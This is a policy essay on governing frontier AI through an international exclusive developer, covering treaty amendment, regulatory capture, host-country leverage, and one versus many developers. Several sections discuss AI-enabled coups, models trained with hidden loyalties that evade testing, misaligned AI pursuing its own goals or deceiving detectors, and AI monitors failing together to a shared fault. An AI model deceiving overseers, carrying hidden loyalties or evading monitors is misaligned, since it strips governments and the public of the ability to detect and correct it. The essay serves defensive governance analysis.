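Deciding who can revoke an AI enforcer involves a similar choice. If any one of the nine governments could switch it off, a violator would do so before cheating, but if all nine had to agree, the violator could keep a faulty enforcer running by refusing. It would help if the ban stayed in force while the AI was suspended. For example, three governments might be able to suspend the AI for a month while the chip locks stayed on and human inspectors took over. A violator with two allies could misuse this power but would still have to get past the locks and the inspectors.

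| Method | What later generations can do | How it could let the danger back in | How it could preserve a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unamendable clause | Replace the whole treaty | Members abandon a treaty they can't amend | Nobody may correct the clause |
| Supermajority | Change it with broad agreement | Enough members make the same error | A minority blocks the repair |
| Sunset date | Let it expire | Members fail to renew in time | Members renew it out of habit |
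| Scheduled review | Reconsider it at fixed times | Members weaken it at a review | Reviews end without agreement |
| Power to revoke the AI | Return enforcement to people | Violators use the power | Officials no longer know when to use it |

### Could governments make only one narrow rule permanent?

The most attractive compromise is for the treaty to make only one rule permanent, such as "nobody may build an AI system that could escape human control". Members could still change the thresholds, voting shares, inspectors and laboratories by ordinary amendment. If the exclusive developer became abusive, they could close it without lifting the ban. People would remain free to govern the rest of their lives as they liked.

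This would remove much of the conflict, but someone would have to decide which systems could escape human control. A fixed compute threshold would need less interpretation, but better algorithms would make it useless. Whoever interpreted the broad wording could in effect amend a ban that was supposed to be unamendable, loosening it by calling a dangerous system controllable or extending it to ordinary software by calling that dangerous.

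Germany's experience shows how much can depend on who interprets a protected text. In 1968 parliament amended the Basic Law to allow secret surveillance of mail and telephone calls, overseen by a body appointed by parliament rather than by the courts themselves. Opponents argued that this violated the protected principles. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. If two of the five judges in the majority had read the same text differently, the court would have struck down the amendment.

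A treaty court with judges from many countries could publish its reasons, which the exclusive developer or an AI enforcer might be less willing or able to do. But the judges would depend on technical experts, many of whom would work for the developer. Members could let a large majority of governments overturn a ruling, although that would reopen the rule to amendment. An AI interpreter might be more consistent than judges, but if its rulings were final, people could no longer revoke its authority over the most important question.

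The rule could also expire once researchers know how to keep such systems under control. That would protect future generations from a ban that was no longer needed, but someone would have to certify that the condition had been met. Everyone might die if they certified it too early, and if they never did, a temporary ban would become permanent without anyone having agreed to that.

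## Could a state, company or faction capture it?

An institution is captured when it is controlled by a party whose interests differ from those it was founded to serve. A captured regime can appear to work normally, with the ban in force, inspectors working and members voting, while one country or company decides who may use frontier AI and for what. The features that made the regime hard to remove then protect the party that captured it.

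Capture can be gradual or sudden. Over decades, officials may come to share the outlook of the companies that advise them and may later employ them, without anyone breaking a rule. Insiders or the country that hosts the computers could also seize control within days. These risks need different safeguards. Limits on lobbying and checks on whether the safety experts all used to work for the same company help against gradual capture, but stopping soldiers from entering a data centre requires physical security.

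### How an industry wins over its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of gradual capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, often to keep out competitors. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

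Voters rarely prevent capture because each of them has little at stake. Suppose a rule costs each of the world's eight billion people one dollar a year and earns one company eight billion dollars. The company can pay hundreds of lawyers to defend the rule, while hardly anyone else would spend an afternoon opposing it.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a broader definition. They define regulatory capture as industry influence leading to a policy that harms the public interest. Influence alone doesn't count, since regulators need companies' technical knowledge. In early 2024 they held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and think tanks, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They asked which policies would amount to capture and how companies were trying to get them.

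In 15 interviews, experts said that companies influenced which issues policymakers discussed. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of the information that reaches officials in 9. Most experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Contrary to Stigler's model, most worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. One example was an attempt to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

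This is a small set of mostly American opinions from before the main political fights over AI. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which shows why capture is hard to diagnose, since people who disagree about the public interest will disagree about whether a policy harms it.

Companies have since put more effort into influencing policy. Wei and colleagues cite a 120 percent rise in the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States between 2022 and 2023. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working on AI by February 2026. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of large AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares these techniques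 to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Lobbyist counts and news coverage are evidence of companies' efforts to influence policy, but they don't measure how often those efforts succeed.

An exclusive developer would be unusually exposed to gradual capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that officials who know they don't understand a fast-changing technology ask the companies that do, and that these companies have their own interests. Today a government can also ask a rival company or a university. After decades with only one frontier laboratory, almost everyone with direct experience of frontier models would work there or have worked there. Forethought's project would also hire existing AI companies to do the work. Those companies would have no votes in the project, but their staff would write the safety reports on which governments voted. The developer could then benefit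 from both kinds of capture at once, with strict limits for everyone else and lenient ones for itself.

Groups other than AI companies would lobby too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies, whose incomes AI threatens, could try to sway a central regulator. An exclusive developer would decide whether to release AI that competes with them. Lawyers who persuaded it to withhold legal AI would make legal advice more expensive without weakening the ban on dangerous systems, but a government that persuaded it to exempt military research might weaken that ban.

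### The dispute over Amodei's plan

The most prominent current accusation of regulatory capture concerns a much milder proposal, which Amodei published on 30 November 2026. He proposes American legislation under which competing companies would stay in business and follow common rules, rather than be replaced by a single international developer, and he opposes a general pause. The government or organisations it licensed would test frontier models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.

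David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". In an Axios column, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up might spend everything it earned. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out in July that the largest companies also already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a certification process requires.

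Much depends on which companies the law covers. In October Sacks said that some ideas in a draft bill written by Anthropic could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft's threshold was 10²⁵ FLOP. Sacks said this was about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. But by Kaplan's account for Anthropic, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, less than ten times the threshold. Sacks may still be right that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, because cheaper chips will let more start-ups pass any fixed limit.

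The main argument for the plan is that voluntary restraint fails if one company defects. Amodei says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies, including his own, as a complete solution. Several of the terms would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. States could pass stricter laws, and complying with the federal law would not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it had carelessly caused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly supports both terms, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about the small models that Sacks wants to protect, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

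Both sides have interests of their own. Companies that keep their weights private would benefit from tighter scrutiny of downloadable models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies warning policymakers about those models. But Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of whether Sacks, who comes from technology investing himself, was being hypocritical. Wei and colleagues had already observed that companies sometimes make accusations of capture that seem self-serving.

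By their definition the charge is premature, since Congress has passed nothing and nobody can yet show a harmful outcome. The worry about who writes the rules is better founded. Anthropic drafted a rule, which would cover its own models, that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Connor Leahy of ControlAI compares such an arrangement to letting players referee their own match. American law can at least keep developers and regulators separate, whereas governments would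 need an exclusive developer's help to regulate it.

### Seizure from inside

Taking power by force has usually required many people to cooperate. The August 1991 coup against Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need by doing the work of people who might refuse.

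Suppose a plot inside the exclusive developer needs 100 people, each with a 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87 percent. If AI systems can replace all but five of them, that chance falls to about 10 percent.

The most direct route to capture is through an AI workforce loyal to one leader. The director of an exclusive developer could order thousands of AI systems working as researchers to divert computing power to a private project and leave it out of the records. Human researchers might object, resign or tell their governments, but AI systems trained to obey the head of the organisation would not. In an AI-run enforcement agency, the director could tell every inspector to overlook one country's data centres, and they would all comply at once.

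Conspirators could give a model a hidden loyalty without running the organisation. Someone with access to training could secretly teach the model to serve a particular person or country, and it would behave normally until it had an opportunity to help. If one situation in a million offers that opportunity, 100,000 tests have only about a 10 percent chance of including one. A disloyal model that helps to train its successors may pass the loyalty on. With an exclusive developer, one corrupted model could end up in every member's ministries and armies, and no member would have an independent frontier model to examine it with. In an enforcement agency, the model could clear one country's secret project while inspecting all the others honestly, so its record would look excellent.

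Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's remaining concern is exclusive access to advanced capabilities, which a single developer would have by design. Its leaders could use a new model, perhaps without safeguards, for months before the members saw it. They could use it to find flaws in the members' computer systems, design weapons or work out how to turn the members against each other. An enforcement agency might have weaker models, but it would know where each country keeps its chips and how it guards them. If the agency could also cancel licences automatically, a faction that controlled the agency could shut down a rival's computers and call this a penalty for cheating.

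Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument assumes AI that can do most of the work of engineers, officials and soldiers. Progress on safety would not necessarily reduce the danger, because the better researchers become at making AI do what its operators intend, the more dependable a usurper's AI staff will be. If the AI is not dependable, it could pursue goals of its own, and there would be no human staff left to control it. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but if a reckless one went ahead, everyone else would share the consequences.

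One remedy is to train the AI staff to refuse orders that break the organisation's charter. That would protect the members from a director who can only give instructions, but not from someone who controls the training, because that person could remove the refusal.

### A host with one vote in nine

Suppose nine governments own the developer. Each has one vote, and important decisions need six votes. One of the nine hosts the only data centre, supplies its electricity and keeps the keys used to sign the chips' software.

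The host's formal power is better measured by how often its vote would change the result than by its 11 percent share of the votes. Its vote changes the result when exactly five of the other eight governments are in favour. If each of the eight is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of this is 56 in 256, or about 22 percent.

Suppose a model does badly in a safety test and the members vote eight to one to stop training it, but the host wants the model for its armed forces. The host's police keep foreign staff out of the building, it leaves the electricity on, and its engineers sign software that ignores the order to stop, so the training continues. If the members had instead voted eight to one for a project the host disliked, it could have cut off the power. The host can get its way in either case whenever it is willing to face the other members' anger.

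The 22 percent figure understates the host's control because it holds only if the members' decisions are carried out, and the host has physical means to prevent that. If it controls only the electricity, it can stop work but can't make the computers do anything. Control of the site lets it detain staff and try to copy the weights. The signing keys let it run whatever it likes. Without the keys, the chips in a seized building would stop working when their licences expired, unless the host could defeat the locks.

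The other members could respond with sanctions or build a new site, but either might come too late. If the host needs three months to finish the model and sanctions take a year to hurt, it will have the model for nine months before it feels much pressure. It may use that time to make itself much harder to punish.

The host might never have to do any of this. Members who know what it could do will avoid proposing anything it would reject. After ten years, the voting record might show the host losing a fifth of all votes, all on minor matters, and someone who studied only the votes would conclude it was an ordinary member.

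The United States has recently shown how much a government can do through its power over companies on its territory, without votes on their boards. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. Axios described officials making such decisions through improvised channels instead of a clear legal framework. Both companies were American, so the United States was not overruling foreign partners. It came closer to that with Intelsat, when it used its control of rockets to limit what a French and German satellite could do.

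A small neutral host, such as Singapore in the plan by Hausenloy and colleagues, would find it harder to withstand sanctions from the other members or to keep out a great power that wanted the site for itself.

### What the safeguards prevent and what they cost

| Safeguard | Attack it addresses | Deadlock or delay it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Divided custody of weights and keys | Misuse by one member or a few insiders | A minority can block urgent updates |
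| Several host countries | Seizure of the only site | Any host can interrupt a joint training run |
| Independent audits | Hidden loyalties, secret projects, gradual drift | New models wait for the auditors |
| Rotation of staff | Cliques and a shared outlook | Experienced people leave |
| Whistleblower protection | Secret orders from the leadership | Investigators must check false reports |
| Members' power to halt work | Open seizure, reckless training | Members can use halts to extract concessions |

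When custody is divided, requiring more members to sign makes the system harder to misuse but easier to block. If n members hold keys and k of them must sign, then n − k + 1 members can block a decision by refusing. With nine members and a threshold of six, it takes six members to misuse the system and four to paralyse it. If the threshold rises to eight, two can paralyse it. The number needed for misuse and the number needed to block always add up to n + 1, so the only way to raise both is to add members. With 15 members and a threshold of ten, it takes ten to misuse the system and six to block it, though 15 governments will probably take longer to agree on anything.

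The arithmetic also assumes that the keyholders act independently. The nine founders in Forethought's proposal are the United States and eight of its allies. Six of them could unlock the weights, so the United States would have to persuade or pressure five allies, several of which rely on it for their defence. Encryption protects weights best when nobody is using them. Chips must decrypt a model's weights to run it, and a host with its own laboratory might then be able to copy them.

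If several countries hosted the chips, a government that seized its own site would get only part of the computing power. With three countries each hosting a third, a training run that takes three months on all the chips would take about nine on the seized ones, which would give the others time to react. But if every site kept a complete copy of the weights to serve users, the weights could be stolen from three places instead of one. If each host had a 1 percent chance per year of seizing its site, the chance of at least one seizure would be about 3 percent a year. The members could reduce this problem by keeping the newest weights at a single site and serving users with older models elsewhere, but that site's host could still seize the newest weights.

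Independent audits are the main defence against hidden loyalties. Auditors would learn more from the training data and the records of who changed it than from testing the finished model, because the tests may never trigger the loyalty. They would also need funding that the developer doesn't control. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise in government for similar reasons. If each audit took 60 to 90 days, the waiting period in Amodei's plan, a developer without rivals could easily accept the delay for a new product. The delay would be harder to accept for an urgent defence against a secret project that was about to succeed.

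Rotating staff breaks up cliques, but with five-year terms the average employee would have only two and a half years' experience. The AI systems would not rotate, so new human managers would rely on them to explain how the organisation worked. Rotation could therefore weaken human factions while strengthening anyone who had secretly gained the loyalty of the AI systems.

Whistleblowers can expose secret orders that auditors miss, if the developer still employs enough people to notice them. The host country's courts cannot be their only protection, because its government may be behind the orders. Employees would need the right to report to any member government and to live in that country afterwards. Some reports will be false and some will contain dangerous technical secrets, so they would have to go to investigators with special clearance. If every investigation paused the suspected project,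 a malicious employee could delay legitimate work by filing a false report.

The members' power to halt work is the last resort against a seizure. Suppose each of nine governments has a 2 percent chance in any month of wanting a halt for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute. If any one of them can order a halt, there will be about two unjustified halts a year. If three must agree and they decide independently, there will be about one every 135 years. Allies in the same trade dispute would not decide independently, so unjustified halts would be more frequent than that. Requiring three governments might also delay a justified halt by weeks in a real emergency, while they reach agreement.

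The host would have only one vote in nine, but it could defeat an order to halt by signing software that ignored it. The other members could stop the computers only if they held the keys and the chips needed regular licences. Three-month licences would let the host keep working for up to three months after the others refused to renew them. One-week licences would cut that to a week at most, but any dispute that lasted a week would also shut down every hospital that relied on those chips. The members would have to settle these terms before the developer had a model worth seizing, because a host that already controlled one would have much less reason to give up the keys.

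## Is one developer safer than many?

Even if nobody captured the exclusive developer, it could cause a catastrophe by mistake. There would be no competitor to spot the mistake, and every member would be using the same models. Supporters of a monopoly accept this risk because one developer has fewer chances to go wrong than ten, and because a developer without rivals has no reason to hurry.

### Ten small risks against one

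Suppose ten companies build frontier AI and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.995^10, or 95.1 percent, so their combined risk is about 4.9 percent a year. If one developer replaces them, total risk falls only if that developer's risk is below 4.9 percent, which means it could be nine times as dangerous as any one of the ten companies and still be an improvement.

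This result depends heavily on the companies failing independently. AI companies hire each other's staff, read the same papers and train similar models on similar data, so one flaw could affect them all. If half of each company's risk came from a flaw they all shared, their combined risk would be only 2.7 percent. If all of it did, the ten together would be no more dangerous than any one of them, so closing nine would not reduce the risk.

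Competition can raise or lower the figure, depending on whether governments restrain that competition. One developer is safer only if its own yearly risk is below the number in the right-hand column of the table.

| Assumption about the ten companies | Combined yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Each has an independent 0.5% risk | 4.9% |
| Half of each company's 0.5% comes from one shared flaw | 2.7% |
| All of it comes from one shared flaw | 0.5% |
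| Racing triples each company's independent risk to 1.5% | 14% |
| A common rule cuts each company's independent risk to 0.1% | 1.0% |

Secret projects also weaken the case for a monopoly. If a ban on rivals leaves a 1 percent yearly chance that somebody causes a catastrophe in secret, the developer's own yearly risk has to be below 3.9 percent, instead of 4.9 percent, for a monopoly to be safer than several competing developers.

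### How much would ending the race help?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories competing while AI advances from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning the market, but the added danger falls on all of them, so each goes faster than they would if they decided jointly.

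With three laboratories racing, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that three laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The chance is 53 percent with two laboratories and 81 percent with four or five. If all three laboratories are bound by one limit on capability research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 6 percent. If the assumed chance is 25 percent instead of 75, the common limit lowers it to about 4 percent.

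Gan's equations also imply a 6 percent risk for a single laboratory, the same as for three laboratories under the common limit. A single laboratory has nobody to beat and bears all the danger it creates, so it would choose the same pace as those three. This assumes that extra laboratories add danger only if they also speed up. If each one carries a fixed danger of its own, a single laboratory's risk is about 4 percent. Ending the race therefore cuts the risk from 75 percent to 6 percent, while going from three laboratories to one removes only about two more points.

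Several developers under one enforced limit would provide most of the benefits of a monopoly. The difficulty is enforcing the limit, because each developer would still gain by secretly going faster.

Rivals might sometimes hold back without being forced. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that risk a shared disaster whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of a steadily rising level of safety. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, mutual restraint is a stable outcome and racing is not. At levels in between, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models until release, so inspectors would need to see what developers use internally.

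That result assumes that firms judge the danger correctly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think such officials would be mistaken even by their own standards, because it is doubtful that the winner could dominate the losers.

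### Would a monopoly go too fast?

Pooling the world's computers could let one developer advance faster than any company does now. Suppose the danger comes from major steps up in capability, each carrying a 1 percent risk, and each of the ten companies takes a step every two years. Together they take five steps a year, which again gives a combined annual risk of 4.9 percent. A pooled project that took five steps a year would be just as dangerous.

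But the single project would have to take each step only once. If all ten companies took ten steps each, they would take 100 risky steps in total, with a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. The single project would take ten, with a chance of just under 10 percent. If haste doubled the danger of each step, the project's risk would rise to 18 percent.

Some steps are probably more dangerous than others. In Gan's main case, three quarters of the danger is in the second half of the climb, which takes only three months at full speed. This supports Forethought's case for speeding up first and slowing down near the end, when even a few months could be very valuable. The project would lose this advantage if it reached that stage early and then didn't stop.

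### Objections from opposite directions

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

They also doubted that a single project would reduce racing as much as people expect. Regulation could slow competing companies, and teams inside a single project might still race each other. Competition also has benefits, since companies examine rivals' systems for faults and publish safety research to look more responsible. China might respond to a merged American project by speeding up. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead.

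Some of this would not apply to an international developer that included China. A regulator able to stop every large training run would itself be a central authority, but it would not own the only frontier models.

Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent and accept that a higher figure could change their answer. But a much higher figure does not favour a monopoly either. MIRI (2025) considered a single project under tight international controls, with all other development banned, and concluded that "by far the likeliest outcome" is that everyone dies.

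Suppose each builder of superintelligence had a 90 percent chance of causing extinction. Ten builders would make extinction practically certain, but even a single builder would leave only a 10 percent chance of survival. If each had a 1 percent chance, cutting ten builders to one would reduce the total risk from almost 10 percent to 1 percent. A monopoly therefore helps most when one attempt would be acceptably safe but ten would be reckless. MIRI thinks even one attempt would be too dangerous.

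A more recent Forethought note, which proposes the Intelsat-style project, tentatively favors an international monopoly over regulated private companies. It also warns that bureaucracy could lead to incompetence, which could lead to an AI takeover.

### Safeguards that fail together

A monopoly's safeguards might share a weakness. Suppose three AI monitors check every training run and each misses 5 percent of breaches. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three miss a given breach is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

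Now suppose a tenth of each monitor's misses come from one fault that all three share. The shared fault alone lets 0.5 percent of breaches past all of them, so the chance that all three miss is about 1 in 200, forty times worse. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason. If each monitor misses a share m of breaches, and a fraction β of those misses come from the shared fault, then

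chance that all three miss ≈ βm + ((1 − β)m)³

Most of the missed breaches here come from faults the monitors share, and adding monitors doesn't reduce those misses. Ten monitors with the same shared fault would still miss about 1 breach in 200. With three monitors, cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the miss rate to about 1 in 1,600.

Even 1 in 200 may be too optimistic. It is based on the assumption that breaches occur at random, but a violator who discovered the shared fault would exploit it every time.

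If only one developer were allowed to build advanced AI, many safeguards could fail for the same reason. The developer might train the monitors, write the safety tests, supply the chips' software and employ most of the people qualified to check all three. Ten companies that relied on the same methods would share some of these weaknesses, but they would at least have separate staff and computers.

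### Theft and sabotage

With a single developer, a thief would have fewer places to attack. If a spy agency had an independent 10 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from each of ten companies, it would have about a 65 percent chance each year of stealing from at least one. Guards, money and government help could also go to one organisation instead of being split among several.

Hadshar and Davidson are not sure that a single project would make theft less likely. It would attract earlier and more serious attacks, and if it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to protect than several companies put together. They expect it to be better at keeping out weaker thieves than at keeping out China, which has the most skill and would have more reason to try. An international project might be even harder to secure because more governments would be involved.

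One theft from a monopoly would probably be worse than one theft from a competitive industry. If a thief stole a model from one of ten similar companies, the other nine would have roughly comparable models and could use them to defend against it. A thief who stole from the only developer would have the most capable AI in the world, and only that developer would have anything comparable.

Sabotage would also do more damage if there were only one developer. If a hostile state destroyed the data centre of one of ten companies, the other nine could keep working. If it disabled the exclusive developer, all the members might lose their newest defences and their best tools for finding secret projects at once. Quieter sabotage could be worse, because someone who corrupted a standard safety test could make every later model look safe.

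### When the authorised developer is wrong

A wrong theory of safety would spread further under a monopoly. Suppose the developer believes it can detect deception by looking for a certain pattern in a model's internal activity, but sufficiently capable models can deceive people without producing that pattern. Every new model would pass the test, and the developer would give its models to ministries, hospitals and inspectors. With several developers, another company using a different test might notice the problem, but that might be too late if the first company had already released the model or lost control of it.

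Suppose there are five approaches to safety, each with an independent 30 percent chance of working. If a developer tries all five, the chance that at least one works is 83 percent, compared with 30 percent if it tries only one. Five competing companies could also try all five, but some would probably build dangerous systems with approaches that don't work. A single developer could study all five and build nothing until it knew which one worked.

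A single developer might not use that freedom well, however. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns that a careless project run by the US government could do more damage than leaving development to companies. She recommends giving each approach its own team, because nobody yet knows which will succeed. The teams would meet regularly and could merge if one direction looked promising. Merging would save effort but bring back the risk of relying on one theory.

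If the developer built a misaligned AI anyway, its monopoly would make recovery harder. No independent AI of similar strength would exist to help contain the misaligned one, which might already be running the inspections. The regime would then have caused the catastrophe, as in the earlier example of a temporary regime.

### One update for every chip

Locked chips need software updates, and a single faulty update could reach all of them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. That fault was easy to notice because the computers stopped working. An update that accidentally disabled the limit on training would leave the chips working normally, so the first person to notice might be someone who wanted to train a forbidden model.

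Staged updates limit the damage by going to a few chips first. But even 1 percent of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips is 200,000, which, if unlocked, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks at the rate used earlier. A first group of 2,000 chips would need about four years. Testers would also have to attempt forbidden training on those chips, because waiting for complaints would not reveal that the limit was gone.

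Staging delays repairs. If the developer waited two weeks at each of four stages, a known security hole would stay open on most chips for about two months. The signers could keep a faster route for emergencies, but an attacker would then try to pass off a malicious update as an emergency repair. Staging also does little against a flaw that someone hides in an update and plans to trigger later.

### Backups that don't restart the race

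In Gan's model, adding one rival to a lone laboratory raises the chance of catastrophe from 6 percent to 53 percent. A second developer is a useful backup against a single point of failure only if it cannot gain by getting ahead, so it would have to obey the same limit as the first or stay inactive until the first one failed.

Separate teams under one legal limit come closest to combining variety with restraint. They could belong to one organisation or several, as long as the same inspectors could stop all of them. Rewarding the team that finishes first would bring back some of the competition between developers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The experiment was a game, so it is weak evidence about professional laboratories, but it is still a reason not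 to base a team's budget on its speed.

Sharing results would help, because a team cannot build a private lead if the others see its findings immediately. Gan finds that complete and immediate sharing slows competing laboratories to the pace of the common limit. But teams that share everything may develop the same theory and the same blind spots. They could share advances in capability but test each other's models separately, comparing conclusions only after each team had reached its own. The findings would also have to stay among teams covered by the legal limit, or they would help hidden projects.

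Hadshar and Davidson suggest two less centralised arrangements. In one, a central project does only the initial training and safety testing, and private companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. This would reduce the project's power and keep competition away from the largest training runs, but the companies might still race to add dangerous abilities. In the other, several projects need a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. The projects would probably race to each approved level and then press for permission to go further.

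Using different monitoring models would reduce the risk that all the monitors fail for the same reason, and it would not create new competitors as long as the monitors stayed within the limit. But under a monopoly, the models might all come from the same developer. Governments could keep models that different companies had trained before the ban, though these would gradually become outdated. Separate teams could train newer ones using different data and methods. Governments would still have to measure how often the monitors missed the same breaches, because models from different developers or teams can make the same mistakes.

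An independent power to halt development works better with a single developer than with several competing ones. If one of Gan's three racing laboratories slows to the pace of the common limit, the other two slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If an exclusive developer stops, no legal rival can take its place. Hastings-Woodhouse would let both technical staff and leaders trigger an emergency pause, and would require a board of technical experts to approve the training of new models. A separate team would estimate the risks, so that the people managing them would not judge their own work.

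Warnings would have to travel quickly for this to work. Hastings-Woodhouse uses the American CRITIC system for urgent intelligence as a template. In its first year, that system cut the time for reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Pausing training would not be enough if the dangerous model was already in use. The developer would need an older model to switch back to, and staff who had practised doing so.

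Fallback rules set out what happens if the central body collapses or its members stop trusting it. If every member could then resume its own project, the race would restart, and many countries could use whatever the developer had learned. Members would also keep teams and chips ready for this, and any that expected to win the race would have a reason to let the body fail. A safer rule would keep the ban in force, block all large training runs, and let hospitals and other users keep running models already judged safe. National inspectors would need their own records and equipment to enforce it.

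| Remedy | Main failure it reduces | Does it keep the race from restarting? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | A wrong safety theory | Yes, if one limit binds them and speed earns no reward |
| Different monitoring models | Breaches that every monitor misses | Yes, if no monitor exceeds the limit |
| Staged updates | One fault that unlocks every chip | Yes, if few chips get each update first |
| Independent power to stop | Reckless or mistaken training | Yes, if no rival may continue |
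| Fallback to a ban | Collapse of the central body | Yes, if national inspectors can enforce it |
| Fallback to national projects | Loss of the only developer | No |

A fallback ban would resemble the regime MIRI wants from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls a halt "the only acceptable mitigation" for misalignment and AI takeover. A halt would end the race without the risk of an accident at an authorised developer, but the world would have no legal frontier laboratory to develop defences or test which safety methods work on more capable systems. If members had created an exclusive developer and it failed, they could use such a ban until they had repaired or replaced it, provided they had agreed beforehand who could declare the failure.
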